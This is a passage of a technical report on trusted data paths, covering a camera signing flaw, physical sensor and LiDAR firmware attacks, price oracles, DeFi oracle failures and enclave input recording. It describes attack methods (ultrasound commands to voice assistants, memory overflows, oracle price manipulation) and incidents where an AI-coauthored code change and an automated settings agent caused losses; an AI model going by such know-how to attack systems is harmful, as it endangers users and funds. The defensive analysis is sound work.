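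Horshack made a graphic with the words "Hacked by Horshack!" and photographed it with a Z6 III on which the signing function was off. A second Z6 III, with signing on, then blended this file with a new exposure that Horshack took with the lens cap on. The blending mode keeps the brighter value at each point:

*result* = max(*first exposure*, *second exposure*).

The second exposure was black, so the result was the imported picture. The camera signed it, and a public verification tool accepted the signature.

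Horshack could have got a signed image of the same graphic by pointing the signing camera at it, but the mode also accepted image data that had never passed through a lens. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later put an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into a raw file, and the camera signed an exact digital copy of it.

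The signature correctly showed that a Z6 III with a valid certificate had produced the file and that nobody had altered it since, so Horshack had not broken the cryptography. The fault was that the camera signed every picture made in multiple-exposure mode without checking the images that went into it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* suggested that the camera could either refuse unsigned input in that mode or leave multiple exposures unsigned. The second repair is simpler and would make little difference to most photographers.

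A C2PA signature is a provenance record that ties a file to a certificate. Unlike an attestation report, it contains no measurement of the program that handled the data. Such a measurement would not have exposed this flaw either, because the camera was running Nikon's unmodified firmware.

If an enclave's program combines a live sensor reading with one stored on the host's disk, and does not check where the stored reading came from, the host can supply an invented reading and the attestation report will still pass verification.

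### After the flaw became public

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September 2025 and suspended the service. Later that month it told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued and that the credentials on their pictures no longer counted as proof of origin. Genuine photographs lost their credentials along with the false ones, because both carried the same kind of valid signature.

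Neither step took full effect at once. The suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already held one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The available verification tools also did not check for revoked certificates by default. Horshack's pictures failed verification when the user turned that check on. PetaPixel reports that Horshack asked the developers of one widely available tool to turn the check on by default.

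The weakness extended beyond Nikon. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 2.2 of the C2PA standard and several programs that check its signatures. It found that programs conforming to the standard accepted signatures from certificates already known to be compromised, and that the C2PA certification scheme approved products without a technical review. Version 2.3 of the standard and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone implemented some of the paper's recommendations. If an automated system's verifier never checks whether a certificate has been revoked, the system will continue to act on false data signed with it.

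Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the camera that October, but the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) do not include a fix for the signing function.

### A genuine photograph of a false scene

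A camera that blocks all imported files can still take a misleading photograph. Suppose an insurer's software pays for repairs as soon as it receives a signed picture of a damaged car. A claimant could display a picture of a wreck on a monitor and photograph the screen. The camera would correctly record the light entering its lens, and the signature would be valid.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* describes a feature that can verify that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat image on a screen. This would block the photograph of the monitor, but the claimant could still pass the check by photographing a neighbour's damaged car.

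*Photo news*, from the German technology site heise, argues that the photographed screen is a weaker objection to C2PA than many people suppose, because provenance includes who took a picture, where, when and with which device. A picture of the American president is not very credible if an unknown person photographed it from a monitor in a village, and much more credible if an agency photographer took it outside the White House. An experienced picture editor can make this judgement, but the insurer's software can make it only if it is designed to require facts such as the car's registration number, the place and the date, and to compare them with the claim. The Reconstructive Authority Model would put these facts in the constructor's list of conditions.

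### When a physical signal misleads the sensor

An attacker may also exploit the sensor's physics without changing the scene. Xiao and colleagues divide these attacks into two groups. An out-of-range attack uses the kind of signal the sensor measures, but makes it too strong or puts it at the wrong frequency. Microphones, for example, respond to some ultrasound, and their circuits can turn it into what looks like recorded speech, so a voice assistant may receive a command that nobody in the room heard. A cross-field attack uses a different kind of signal from the one the sensor measures. Laser light can produce a false recording in a microphone, and sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny weight in an accelerometer.

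Analogue-to-digital converters add a weakness called aliasing. A converter that takes *f*ₛ samples a second records a signal at a much higher frequency *f* as if it had the frequency

*f*ₐ = |*f* − *k f*ₛ|,

where *k* is the whole number nearest to *f*/*f*ₛ. At 100 samples a second, a vibration at 101 Hz looks like a slow movement at 1 Hz unless a filter removes it first. The converter is working normally, and the samples alone do not reveal which of the two vibrations produced them.

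These attacks all happen before the reading becomes digital, so a trusted path such as SensorGuard-RV would protect a false value just as it would a true one. It is less clear how often the attacks would succeed outside a laboratory. Xiao and colleagues note that some researchers doubt the attacks are practical, and they compare them by range, equipment cost and how much the attacker needs to know about the sensor.

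A manufacturer or repairer could also build the weakness in. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SenTrojan*, added or altered a few simple components in the analogue circuits of 14 sensors. The sensors behaved almost normally until they received a particular physical signal, and then gave false readings or stopped working. The signal triggered these failures more than 95% of the time on average. The alterations contain no software, so they would not change a measurement of the sensor's firmware.

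### Malware inside a LiDAR

LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and combines the measurements into a three-dimensional map called a point cloud. Many self-driving vehicles use it to find obstacles. A LiDAR unit contains its own processor and firmware, so its code as well as its circuits can cause false readings.

In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) tested what malicious firmware in a LiDAR unit could do. The LiDAR maker Ouster helped them install dormant malware in a modified version of its firmware, in a closed test environment. A coded light signal sent from a distance activated the malware, which then added objects to the point cloud or removed them before the data left the sensor. A signature on the outgoing point cloud would therefore have been valid.

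Activation worked from up to 300 feet away and on a vehicle passing at 35 miles an hour. An object-recognition program identified an invented human shape as a person. Hallyburton and Pajic also tested a self-driving vehicle running its unmodified software. When the malware cut off the point cloud, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When it added obstacles, the vehicle swerved and eventually abandoned its task. When it removed a real obstacle from the data, the vehicle drove into that obstacle.

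The vehicle thus had a safe response to missing data, as Fernandez recommends, but it did not detect the altered point cloud as a fault. An empty region in a point cloud normally means open space, so the data looked complete.

The experiment shows the damage that malicious firmware could cause, but because Ouster helped, it does not show how easily a criminal could install that firmware. Hallyburton and Pajic state that the experiment does not indicate a vulnerability in Ouster's commercial products. They argue that three gaps in the usual protections could let somebody install such firmware.

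A vehicle's main computer usually verifies its software at startup, but a sensor may have no such check and may not attest its code to the main computer. Without that attestation, the main computer has no evidence of what code produced the point cloud it uses.

A signature on firmware does not show how the code was written. If a supplier's employee inserts malware before the manufacturer signs the firmware, the malicious version carries a valid signature. Attestation would not detect the malware either, because the malicious version would be the approved one. One compromised version could reach every unit in a production run.

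Finally, the signature typically covers the main firmware but not calibration tables and other settings that technicians can change in the field. Suppose a pulse returns after 200 nanoseconds. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so the distance to the object is

0.3 × 200 / 2 = 30 metres.

If a false entry in the calibration table adds 5 metres, the unit reports an object 30 metres away as 35 metres away, while its firmware and attestation measurement stay the same. Including the table in the attestation measurement would reveal the change. But manufacturers often calibrate units individually, so the verifier might need a separate expected value for each unit, and a new one after each legitimate recalibration.

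### Signing earlier, attesting the sensor and comparing readings

Signing data closer to the sensor prevents software further along the path from substituting its own. If the Z6 III's image sensor had signed each exposure, and the multiple-exposure mode had accepted only exposures with that signature, it would have rejected Horshack's imported files. But blending two exposures or compressing a picture changes the data and invalidates the sensor's signature, so the firmware has to sign the result again. This second signature is only as reliable as the firmware's rule for accepting input. Early signing also doesn't protect against a photographed monitor, a vibration that causes false accelerometer readings, or malware that acts before the data is signed.

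If a LiDAR attests its firmware, the vehicle's main computer can refuse its data when the firmware differs from the approved version. This detects firmware replaced after approval, and changed calibration if the measurement covers it. It does not detect malware that the manufacturer unknowingly approved, which requires an independent audit of the source code, or altered analogue circuits, which require inspection of the hardware. Hallyburton and Pajic regard protecting the sensor's firmware as the first priority and attesting it while it runs as the next. They caution that attestation could add delay and new points of failure.

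Comparing sensors can catch errors whatever their cause, because it tests the reading itself. A camera may show an obstacle that is missing from the LiDAR point cloud, and a satellite position may contradict an accelerometer that an attacker is shaking with sound. Yet the vehicle that hit the obstacle was already combining its LiDAR with cameras that the malware had not touched. Hallyburton and Pajic suggest that the vehicle's software relied mainly on LiDAR to locate obstacles. They rank comparison below the other two defences, but they did not test a specific method, and a system that braked whenever the camera and the LiDAR disagreed might have avoided the collision. Xiao and colleagues conclude more generally that combining sensors cannot completely defend against physical attacks.

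Two sensors that disagree also do not show which one is wrong. To outvote *f* faulty sensors by simple majority, a system needs at least 2*f* + 1 that measure the same thing, so it needs three to overrule one. The benefit depends on their failing independently. If each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong together about 0.03% of the time:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

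If all three sensors are the same model and run the same compromised firmware, the attacker can falsify all of them at once, and the vote offers no protection. Sensors from different makers that work on different physical principles are therefore more useful than several sensors of the same model.

When the comparison finds a conflict it cannot resolve, the execution gate can restrict the action, for example by slowing the vehicle. This makes a collision less likely, but it also lets anyone who can disturb a single sensor slow or stop the vehicle.

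## A genuine price feed that produced a wrong price

A smart contract is a program that holds and moves digital money on a blockchain. Unlike a vehicle, it has no sensors of its own. Every computer in the network runs the contract and must get the same result, so the contract cannot look up a price on a website that might return a different price to each computer. An oracle has to supply the price. The contract then acts on it immediately, and its payments are normally final.

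### Proving where web data came from

An oracle that has fetched a price from a website cannot easily prove where the price came from. Most websites protect their traffic with TLS, the encryption protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". The site identifies itself with a certificate at the start of a session, but after that the site and the oracle authenticate their messages with keys they share. The oracle can therefore use those keys to forge a reply from the website.

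Town Crier, an academic system presented in 2016, keeps those keys from the oracle's operator by putting one end of the connection in an Intel SGX enclave. When a contract requests a price, a program in the enclave opens a TLS session with the website and checks its certificate. The session keys never leave the enclave, so the host handles only encrypted packets, which it can delay but not read or alter. The program extracts the price from the page and signs it with a private key generated inside the enclave.

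The contract then only has to check that signature. Verifying a full attestation report on a blockchain would be expensive, so users verify it beforehand to confirm that the public key belongs to an enclave with the expected measurement. The method works only if the attested connection ends in that enclave. Hacking Distributed (2017) announced a public version for Ethereum, from which contracts could request coin prices and other data.

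Some of the same researchers later removed the need for an enclave with *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019), which splits the user's end of the TLS session between the user, called the prover, and the verifier. Each holds part of the key that authenticates messages, so neither can forge one alone. The verifier hands over its part only after the prover has received the website's reply and committed to it cryptographically. The prover can then check the reply, but it is too late to substitute a forged one. The prover can also reveal a single field, or prove a statement such as "the balance exceeds 1,000 dollars" without revealing the balance.

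Over a long-distance connection, the shared handshake took 2.85 seconds and the query 2.52 seconds. Proofs for three trial applications took another 3 to 13 seconds.

DECO also guards against quoting out of context. A bank's web page may show both a balance and a credit limit, and a dishonest prover could reveal the limit and call it the balance. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the prover to show that the number came from the expected field. This stops the prover from misrepresenting the page, but the program that receives the number can still misuse it. Their definition of security also assumes that the website is honest and its reply is true.

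### A trading agent with two kinds of proof

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in VeriTrade, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency. The agent gets prices from the data service CoinGecko and betting odds from Polymarket. It sends them to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and carries out the model's decision on an exchange. Each decision comes with a proof that anyone can check, so users do not have to trust the person who runs the agent.

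VeriTrade uses a TEE proxy for the market data, which works like Town Crier, and web proofs for the model's answers, which are closer to DECO. In a web proof, a separate party called a notary takes part in the TLS session without seeing its contents and signs a commitment to the transcript. Requests to the model contain a secret access key and perhaps a private prompt. A TEE proxy would handle both in readable form, so anyone who broke into its enclave could steal them. The market data doesn't carry this risk because the prices are public.

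Grigor and colleagues measured what each method adds to a short request sent to several models. The web-proof figures below include the last message of a 32-message conversation, when the transcript is much longer.

| Model | Direct request | TEE proxy | Web proof, first message | Web proof, 32nd message |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
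| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |

In VeriTrade, an authenticated trading decision took 4.20 seconds on average when the request to the model went through a TEE proxy and 5.80 seconds with a web proof, over 20 runs of each. Grigor and colleagues chose the web proof for its secrecy and accepted the extra 1.6 seconds because the agent trades only periodically.

The proofs depend on CoinGecko and the other services working as specified. They also do not guarantee freshness, so whoever runs the agent could use an old proof of a genuine price from last week to support a trade today. Even a current, genuine number can cause a large loss if the program using it misinterprets it.

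### One missing multiplication at Moonwell

Moonwell is a lending service run by smart contracts instead of a bank. Users deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. If the collateral becomes worth too little compared with the debt, anyone may liquidate the loan, which means repaying part of the debt and taking collateral worth slightly more in return. Liquidation protects the lenders, and because it is profitable, programs watch for opportunities around the clock.

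One accepted form of collateral was cbETH, a token that the exchange Coinbase issues for ether, the currency of Ethereum, that its customers have locked up to earn rewards. The rewards accumulate, so in February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get a price in dollars, a program has to multiply two numbers:

1.12 ether per cbETH × 1,964 dollars per ether ≈ 2,200 dollars per cbETH.

On 15 February a new configuration left out the second number. The contract read the ratio 1.12 as a price of 1.12 dollars, which understated the value of cbETH by 99.95%.

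Moonwell did not use a TEE. It took its data from Chainlink, a network whose operators sign price readings. Chainlink's page for the *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate* feed labels it as an exchange rate quoted in ether. The number was therefore genuine and correctly labelled.

Rekt's *Moonwell*, which relays the protocol's own post-mortem, reports that a contributor submitted code to introduce new Chainlink contracts across Moonwell's markets. An automated reviewer commented on it, human reviewers approved it, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's token holders were in favour. The change took effect at 18:01 UTC. Liquidation programs began seizing cbETH in the same block (a batch of transactions that the blockchain records together). Four minutes later, Moonwell's risk manager, Anthias Labs, noticed the discrepancy and cut the limit on borrowing cbETH to almost nothing. Liquidations continued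 because correcting the price configuration required a vote and a waiting period totalling five days.

The liquidators seized 1,096.317 cbETH. At the contract's price that was worth

1,096.317 × 1.12 ≈ 1,228 dollars,

while the market value was about 2.4 million dollars.

Suppose a borrower had deposited 10 cbETH, worth 22,000 dollars, and borrowed 11,000 dollars against it. The contract then valued the collateral at 11.20 dollars, so a liquidator could repay about 11 dollars of the loan and take all ten tokens. The borrower kept the 11,000 dollars but lost collateral worth 22,000, and so was about 11,000 dollars worse off. The remaining debt of roughly 10,989 dollars had no collateral behind it, so the borrower had little reason to repay it. The protocol bears the loss on such a loan, which is called bad debt.

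A smaller group used the error in the other direction, by borrowing cbETH. If the contract lent up to 80% of the collateral's value, someone who deposited $100 could have borrowed 71 cbETH, worth about $157,000. Lowering the borrowing limit stopped this but did not help borrowers who were facing liquidation.

Moonwell was left with $1,779,044.83 of bad debt across 11 currencies. The largest share, $1,033,393, was in cbETH, probably because of the second group. Borrowers also lost money, with 181 of them losing a net total of about $2.68 million, according to a report on the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Moonwell's recovery proposal would pay them about $310,000 at once and the rest over 12 months from future income. The plan needed another vote before it could be carried out (The Cryptonomist, 2026).

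The incident became known as an AI failure because the record of the code change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database with an AI-generated summary, also attributes the faulty code to the model. The contributions that Rekt lists for the model are repairs to data validation and tests, not the choice of price feed, so it is unclear whether the model introduced the error or failed to notice it. One of its repairs was a test that the price must be greater than zero, which a price of 1.12 passes.

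### What an enclave would have changed

Suppose Moonwell had used a Town Crier-style enclave to fetch the ratio. The TLS certificate would have been valid, the measurement would have matched, and the enclave would have signed the true value, 1.12. The contract would still have produced the same wrong price.

Moving the price calculation into the enclave would not have helped by itself either. The expected measurement would have been the faulty program's, as with the program that read euros as dollars. The oracle-extended system in Fernandez's model would also have received a correct number and could have misread it.

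An enclave could have exposed an operator who altered the ratio or loaded a program that the voters had not approved, but neither happened at Moonwell. Attestation is most useful when outsiders cannot tell which program is running. At Moonwell they could tell, and they could also inspect the proposed code before the vote, but those who did missed the faulty calculation.

A check on units would have caught the error. If each price carried its currency as part of the signed data, and the lending contract accepted only dollars, the contract would have rejected a number quoted in ether. This check adds almost no overhead, and it would still accept valid prices during a crash because a crash does not change the currency of a quote. It would not detect a false price in the right currency.

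### A true price from an empty market

A week after the Moonwell incident, on 22 February 2026, an attacker emptied a lending pool run by YieldBlox on the Stellar blockchain. The pool accepted a token called USTRY as collateral and took its price from trades on Stellar's own exchange. According to Protos' *YieldBlox lending pool hit by $10M hack on Stellar*, that market had seen less than a dollar of trade an hour, and the firm that normally offered to buy and sell had withdrawn.

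The attacker bought up the few remaining offers and placed new ones at extreme prices, which moved USTRY from about 1.06 dollars to 107. The oracle, Reflector, passed this price to the pool. Rekt's *Yieldblox* estimates that the attacker deposited about 153,000 USTRY, worth about 160,000 dollars. At 107 dollars each, the pool valued them at more than 16 million dollars, and the attacker borrowed other currencies worth 10.2 million dollars against them.

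Reflector maintained that it had "quoted correct prices", which was true in the narrow sense that the oracle accurately reported a trade that took place. In a fuller statement, quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *YieldBlox lending pool drained of $10.2 million*, the firm added that nobody can quote an adequate price for a market with one market maker and almost no trading. BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) blames the pool's operator for relying on a price that was so easy to move, and finds no flaw in the underlying lending software.

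An enclave that read the exchange directly would have signed the price of 107 dollars. The unit and the calculation were both correct, so the check that would have protected Moonwell's borrowers would have accepted this price. In addition to the latest price, the pool needed evidence about the market, such as the past day's trading volume.

A source can also be wrong without anyone intending to deceive. On 4 November 2025, Moonwell received a Chainlink price of about 1.65 million ether for one wrsETH, another token based on ether and normally worth about one ether. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction* reports that an attacker began borrowing against the inflated token within 30 seconds. Accounts of the cause differ. Rekt links it to turmoil in the token's market after a theft elsewhere the day before, which would make it partly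 a market problem. But at ether's price at the time, the feed valued one token at 5.8 billion dollars, which is hard to see as anything but an error in the feed. The signature would show who supplied the price, which may help in a claim for compensation, but it would not have prevented the loans.

### Limits on plausible prices

A lending contract can reject any price that differs too much from the last one it accepted. A 20% limit would have rejected Moonwell's $1.12, the wrsETH price and YieldBlox's $107. At Moonwell, however, the limit would have had to be in the lending contract and apply to the final dollar price. If it had been part of the configuration that the proposal replaced, the new version might have started with no earlier price to compare against.

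A patient attacker can stay within the limit. Raising a price by 19% at each update multiplies it by about 110 after 27 updates (1.19²⁷). In an active market, other traders would sell into the rise and make this expensive, but a market as empty as USTRY's might have no such traders.

In a real crash, the limit can keep the contract using an outdated price. Suppose a borrower has deposited 10 ether at 2,000 dollars each and owes 14,000 dollars. The price then falls 40% to 1,200 dollars between two updates, and the contract rejects the new price. The collateral is now worth 12,000 dollars, but the contract still values it at 20,000, so nobody can liquidate the loan. If ether keeps falling, the lenders' loss grows. Borrowing also has to stop, because otherwise somebody could buy ether for 1,200 dollars and borrow 1,600 against it.

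For a heavily traded currency this should be rare. Chainlink normally updates the dollar price of ether whenever it moves by 0.5%, so even a steep fall usually arrives in small steps. The danger is greatest when network congestion delays updates, which is likely in a crash. A contract that rejects a price therefore needs a way to accept the new level once other evidence confirms it.

Tighter limits catch smaller errors but can also cause losses. The lending service Aave caps the exchange rate its contracts will accept for wstETH, another token for locked-up ether. On 10 March 2026, a newly deployed automated agent changed the settings and pushed this cap below the true rate. According to *Post-Mortem*, the incident report on Aave's forum, the contracts then valued wstETH about 2.85% too low. Many of the affected borrowers were using a mode that allows very large loans against closely related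 assets, so this small error was enough to trigger liquidations.

The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. Aave had no bad debt and promised compensation. The risk adviser LlamaRisk, in its *Post-Mortem*, called for better testing and oversight of such agents. The design of the limit also contributed to the losses, because Aave's contracts replaced the true rate with the ceiling and continued to allow liquidations. If they had suspended liquidations when the rate exceeded the ceiling, the mistaken setting would have caused a pause instead.

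### Comparing several feeds

Chainlink already compares readings within a feed. For the price of ether in dollars, 31 computers called nodes each submit a reading, and the feed publishes the median, or middle value. The system requires at least 21 readings and tolerates up to 10 dishonest nodes. Within that limit, most of the readings are honest, as with redundant sensors, so the median stays within the range of the honest readings.

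The range of honest readings can be wide. *Validity Is Not Enough* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues) examined 84,097 published price reports and found that honest readings of ether differed by as much as 13.13% of its price. In simulations based on these records, dishonest nodes could move the published price by up to 8.47% while staying within the range of honest readings.

This comparison had no bearing on the error at Moonwell, since the nodes could all report that one cbETH was worth 1.12 ether. Moonwell would have needed a second price for cbETH, quoted in dollars and set up separately, because two feeds that passed through the same faulty configuration would have given the same wrong price. A contract that received 1.12 from one source and 2,200 from the other could have stopped lending and liquidating until somebody found out which was right.

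Correct feeds can disagree because they update at different moments. In March 2025 three borrowers on Morpho, another lending service, lost collateral worth about 14 ether because the prices of cbETH and ether had not updated together. According to an explanation in the forum thread *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000*, this mismatch caused the loss and the feed was not manipulated. The market allowed loans of up to 94.5% of the collateral's value, so a borrower at 94% could be liquidated if the calculated price ratio of cbETH to ether fell by little more than half a percent.

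The permitted difference between feeds has to allow for such gaps, which widen in a crash. On 10 October 2025, prices on different exchanges moved far apart, and an attacker used the mispricing to borrow from Moonwell. A proposal published by Alea Research put the resulting bad debt at about 1.7 million dollars. A contract that stopped whenever its feeds disagreed might have prevented those loans, but it would also have stopped the liquidations that protect lenders in a falling market.

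### Waiting before an irreversible action

A liquidator could take collateral in the same block as the wrong price, while the people who knew about the error had to wait out Moonwell's five-day delay before correcting it. The configuration change that caused the error had also taken days, and in that time nobody compared the resulting price with the market price of cbETH. An automated trial of the new configuration would have shown a price of $1.12. Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer whom Rekt quotes, pointed out that the project had tests, but none that checked whether a price was sensible.

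Requiring liquidators to give ten minutes' notice would have helped only if somebody could also suspend liquidations or restore the old feed. Anthias Labs found the error in four minutes, but it could change borrowing limits but not correct the price, so the liquidations would still have started six minutes after that.

Delaying liquidation costs lenders money when the reported price is correct. The borrower with 10 ether owes 14,000 dollars. At 1,600 dollars per ether, the collateral is worth 16,000 dollars and a liquidator can recover the whole debt. If the price falls another 15% during the notice period, the collateral is worth 13,600 dollars and the lenders are short by 400 dollars. A contract can reduce this cost by delaying liquidation only after a price has failed a range check or a comparison, and it can still let borrowers repay debt or add collateral during the delay.

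The power to suspend liquidations also creates disputes over who may use it. In June 2022 the developers of Solend, a lending service on the Solana blockchain, feared that liquidating one very large borrower would overwhelm the exchanges. If Solana's currency fell to 22.30 dollars, the contract would automatically sell up to a fifth of that borrower's collateral. Fortune (2022) reports that the developers pushed through a vote to take control of the account and sell the collateral privately, then reversed course after a public outcry. Borrowers had chosen a service with fixed rules, and its developers had proposed to seize an account before those rules allowed a liquidation.

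## Recording what enters an enclave after it starts

The Moonwell contract ran exactly as written, but its developers had approved a mistake. A program can also start with the right code and then stop following it because an attacker has sent an input that exploits a bug. *Designing a Provenance Analysis for SGX Enclaves* (2022) explains that attestation on Intel's SGX proves that an enclave started correctly but does not capture attacks on it while it runs.

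### Taking over a program through its input

Suppose the constructor for the bank transfer is written in C, which does not automatically check whether data fit in the memory reserved for them. The constructor copies each regulatory notice into a 256-byte buffer and stores the transfer limit, $10,000, in the next eight bytes. If the host sends a false notice of 264 bytes and the constructor does not check its length, the last eight bytes overwrite the limit and can raise it to $10 million.

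An hour later, someone requests a transfer of $5 million. The constructor approves it under the new limit and obtains an attestation report on the request *x* and the decision *r*. The report passes every check, because the measurement is the approved one and *d* is the correct hash of the nonce, *x* and *r*. The false notice is not part of *x*, so the verifier never receives it.

Security researchers call this a data-only attack, because the program still runs its own instructions but on corrupted data. If the overwritten bytes had held the address of the next instruction, the attacker could have made the program jump straight to the line that approves a transfer, which is called control-flow hijacking. An attacker with that much control can also make the program hash a harmless message in place of the one it received.

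Checking the regulator's signature first would stop the false notice, unless the bug is in the code that handles signatures and encryption. *EXIA* (Huang, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found memory errors in TLS software for enclaves. A malicious host could exploit such errors to take over the encrypted connection that an oracle like Town Crier depends on. Languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors, but one of the affected programs came from a Rust toolkit.

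### How EXIA records inputs

Huang and colleagues observe that attacks of this kind begin when something the user did not expect enters the enclave, so their system, EXIA, records everything that enters.

The record has to be out of reach of the program it concerns, since an attacker may take that program over. AMD's SEV-SNP offers four privilege levels inside a protected virtual machine, numbered from 0, the most powerful, to 3. EXIA puts its recorder at level 0, the protected program at level 2, and the operating system and host program at level 3. Each input then goes through three steps:

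1. The recorder copies the input into a buffer that the host cannot change.
2. It hashes the copy and adds the hash to the record.
3. It sets a flag on the buffer. The protected program reads the input only if it finds the flag, and then clears both.

Because the recorder hashes its own copy, the host cannot swap the input afterwards. The flag stops the host from rerunning the program on an old input without going through the recorder. Huang and colleagues call it a freshness flag, but it does not indicate the age of the data, so a bank balance from last week would receive it too.

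The record is a hash chain. It starts from a fixed value *E*₀, and each input *e*ᵢ changes it to

*E*ᵢ = Hash(*E*ᵢ₋₁, Hash(*e*ᵢ)).

The final value depends on every input and on their order. In the bank example, the 264-byte notice enters the chain before the program copies it into a space too small to hold it. The attacker may control the program a moment later, but cannot remove the notice from the record.

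A program also receives data from the operating system through system calls, such as when it reads a file. EXIA records this data as input, and the program halts if it encounters an unexpected system call. EXIA does not record interruptions that the operating system can handle without affecting the program, so the verifier does not need to know when they happened.

### What the verifier does with the record

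The verifier first checks the launch measurement as usual, which also establishes that the approved recorder is in place. It then receives the final value of the chain with the program's response. It computes its own chain from the inputs it expected and rejects the response if the two values differ. It can update its chain as it sends each input, so it does not have to keep copies of the inputs. If it compares the values after every input, it can also tell where they first diverged.

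Huang and colleagues prove that the first malicious input always enters the record before it can take effect. They conclude that if the launch measurement and the record both match, the program is in a trusted state. "Trusted" here means only that the approved program has received the expected inputs and no others. If an expected input triggers a bug, the record still matches. Huang and colleagues class this as a reliability problem rather than a security problem, but a constructor that miscalculates after a genuine notice can still approve a bad transfer.

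EXIA also does not block the malicious input. The program processes it immediately, and the verifier detects the attack only when it compares the two chains. An execution gate that relies on EXIA must therefore hold the payment until that comparison is complete, and the comparison must run outside the suspect program.

The main restriction is that the verifier must know all the inputs. This is easy when a customer rents an enclave and supplies every query, or when someone checks that a model was trained on a public dataset. It is much harder with the bank's constructor, which receives risk scores, notices and device data from several organisations.

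If the host supplied a list of everything it delivered, the verifier could recompute the chain from it. A match would prove that nothing was missing, added or out of order. But the verifier would still have to judge each entry, for instance by checking its signature and length. It would recognize the 264-byte notice as abnormal only if it knew what a normal notice looked like.

EXIA also relies on a correctly working processor, a recorder with no exploitable bugs, and a protected program that takes input only through EXIA's functions. The AMD version adds about 2,000 lines of code that users have to trust. EXIA is not designed to stop attacks that infer secrets from timing or physically tamper with the hardware.

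### Two small attacks and eight workloads

Huang and colleagues wrote two short programs to test the defence. One copied input into a space that was too small, and the other used memory that the host had already released. They report that EXIA defends against both attacks, but they give no detection rate or count of false alarms, and they did not attack a full-sized application. EXIA protects the second program by no longer sharing the memory with the host, so that test provides little evidence about the record itself.

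They measured the overhead more thoroughly. The first four rows below come from a server with an AMD processor. The others come from Penglai, a research TEE for the open RISC-V processor design, which ran in an emulator.

| Workload | Added running time |
|---|---:|
| Training LeNet-5, a small image classifier | 0.80–5.89% |
| Training AlexNet, a larger one | 0.44–4.72% |
| Classifying images with LeNet-5 | 1.15–18.30% |
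| Classifying images with AlexNet | 0.53–2.58% |
| Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model | 0.47% |
| Database commands | 0.29–1.38% |
| Creating, finding and deleting cryptographic keys | 0.06–1.95% |
| Signing messages and verifying signatures | 2.13–2.14% |

The overhead for the image classifiers was highest when images arrived one at a time and lowest in large batches. A constructor usually handles one request at a time and does little computation on each, so the low figures in the table are a poor guide to its overhead.

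The absolute times are more useful. On the AMD server, passing in *n* pages of 4 kilobytes each took about

0.038 + 1.51*n* milliseconds.

A short regulatory notice fits on one page and takes about 1.5 milliseconds to record, which hardly matters for a bank transfer. A one-megabyte LiDAR point cloud fills 256 pages and would take about 387 milliseconds, during which a car at 35 miles an hour travels six metres. Nearly all of this time is spent on hashing, which runs at only 2.7 megabytes a second. Ordinary software on a modern server can compute the same hash far faster, so a better implementation should reduce the delay considerably.

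### Attesting the path through the program

Other methods examine what the program does with its inputs. The simplest extension of launch attestation is a proof of execution, which shows that particular code ran and was not merely loaded. Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2025), in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems*, describe low-cost designs that produce such proofs on cheap microcontrollers, even if an attacker has compromised the device's software. They see this as a way to protect sensor data from the outset. The verifier has to specify which code should have run.

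Control-flow attestation adds evidence of the path the program took through its code. The device records each branch or jump, and the verifier checks the sequence against the paths the program permits, which an analyst or automatic tool has to work out beforehand. The check would expose an attacker who jumped straight to the approval line, but not the one who raised the transfer limit, because in that case the program reached its approval by the normal route.

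Data-flow attestation tracks values and can show that nobody altered a variable between when the program stored it and when it used it. It would detect the changed limit if the limit was among the variables it tracked. Huang and colleagues object that such schemes usually require special analysis of the program or changes to it. *OAT*, a 2020 system for small embedded devices, addresses both hijacked control flow and data-only attacks under the name "Operation Execution Integrity".

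EXIA would expose either attack on the bank's constructor without anyone listing the permitted paths or the important variables. But it requires the verifier to know the inputs, and a drone's operator cannot know thousands of sensor readings from a flight. Control-flow and data-flow attestation suit the drone better because they require the verifier to know the program instead.

The number of events is then the main difficulty. *ARI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counted more than 3.1 million control-flow events a second in ArduCopter, an open-source program that flies drones. Recording them all with existing methods added 522% to the program's running time, enough to stop the drone from flying.

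ARI reduces the load by dividing the software into isolated compartments. It records the detailed path through the code and the important variables only in the critical compartments. It also records every transfer between compartments and when it happened. When the code that keeps the drone level was marked as critical, ARI added 10.7% to the running time, and no task missed its deadline.

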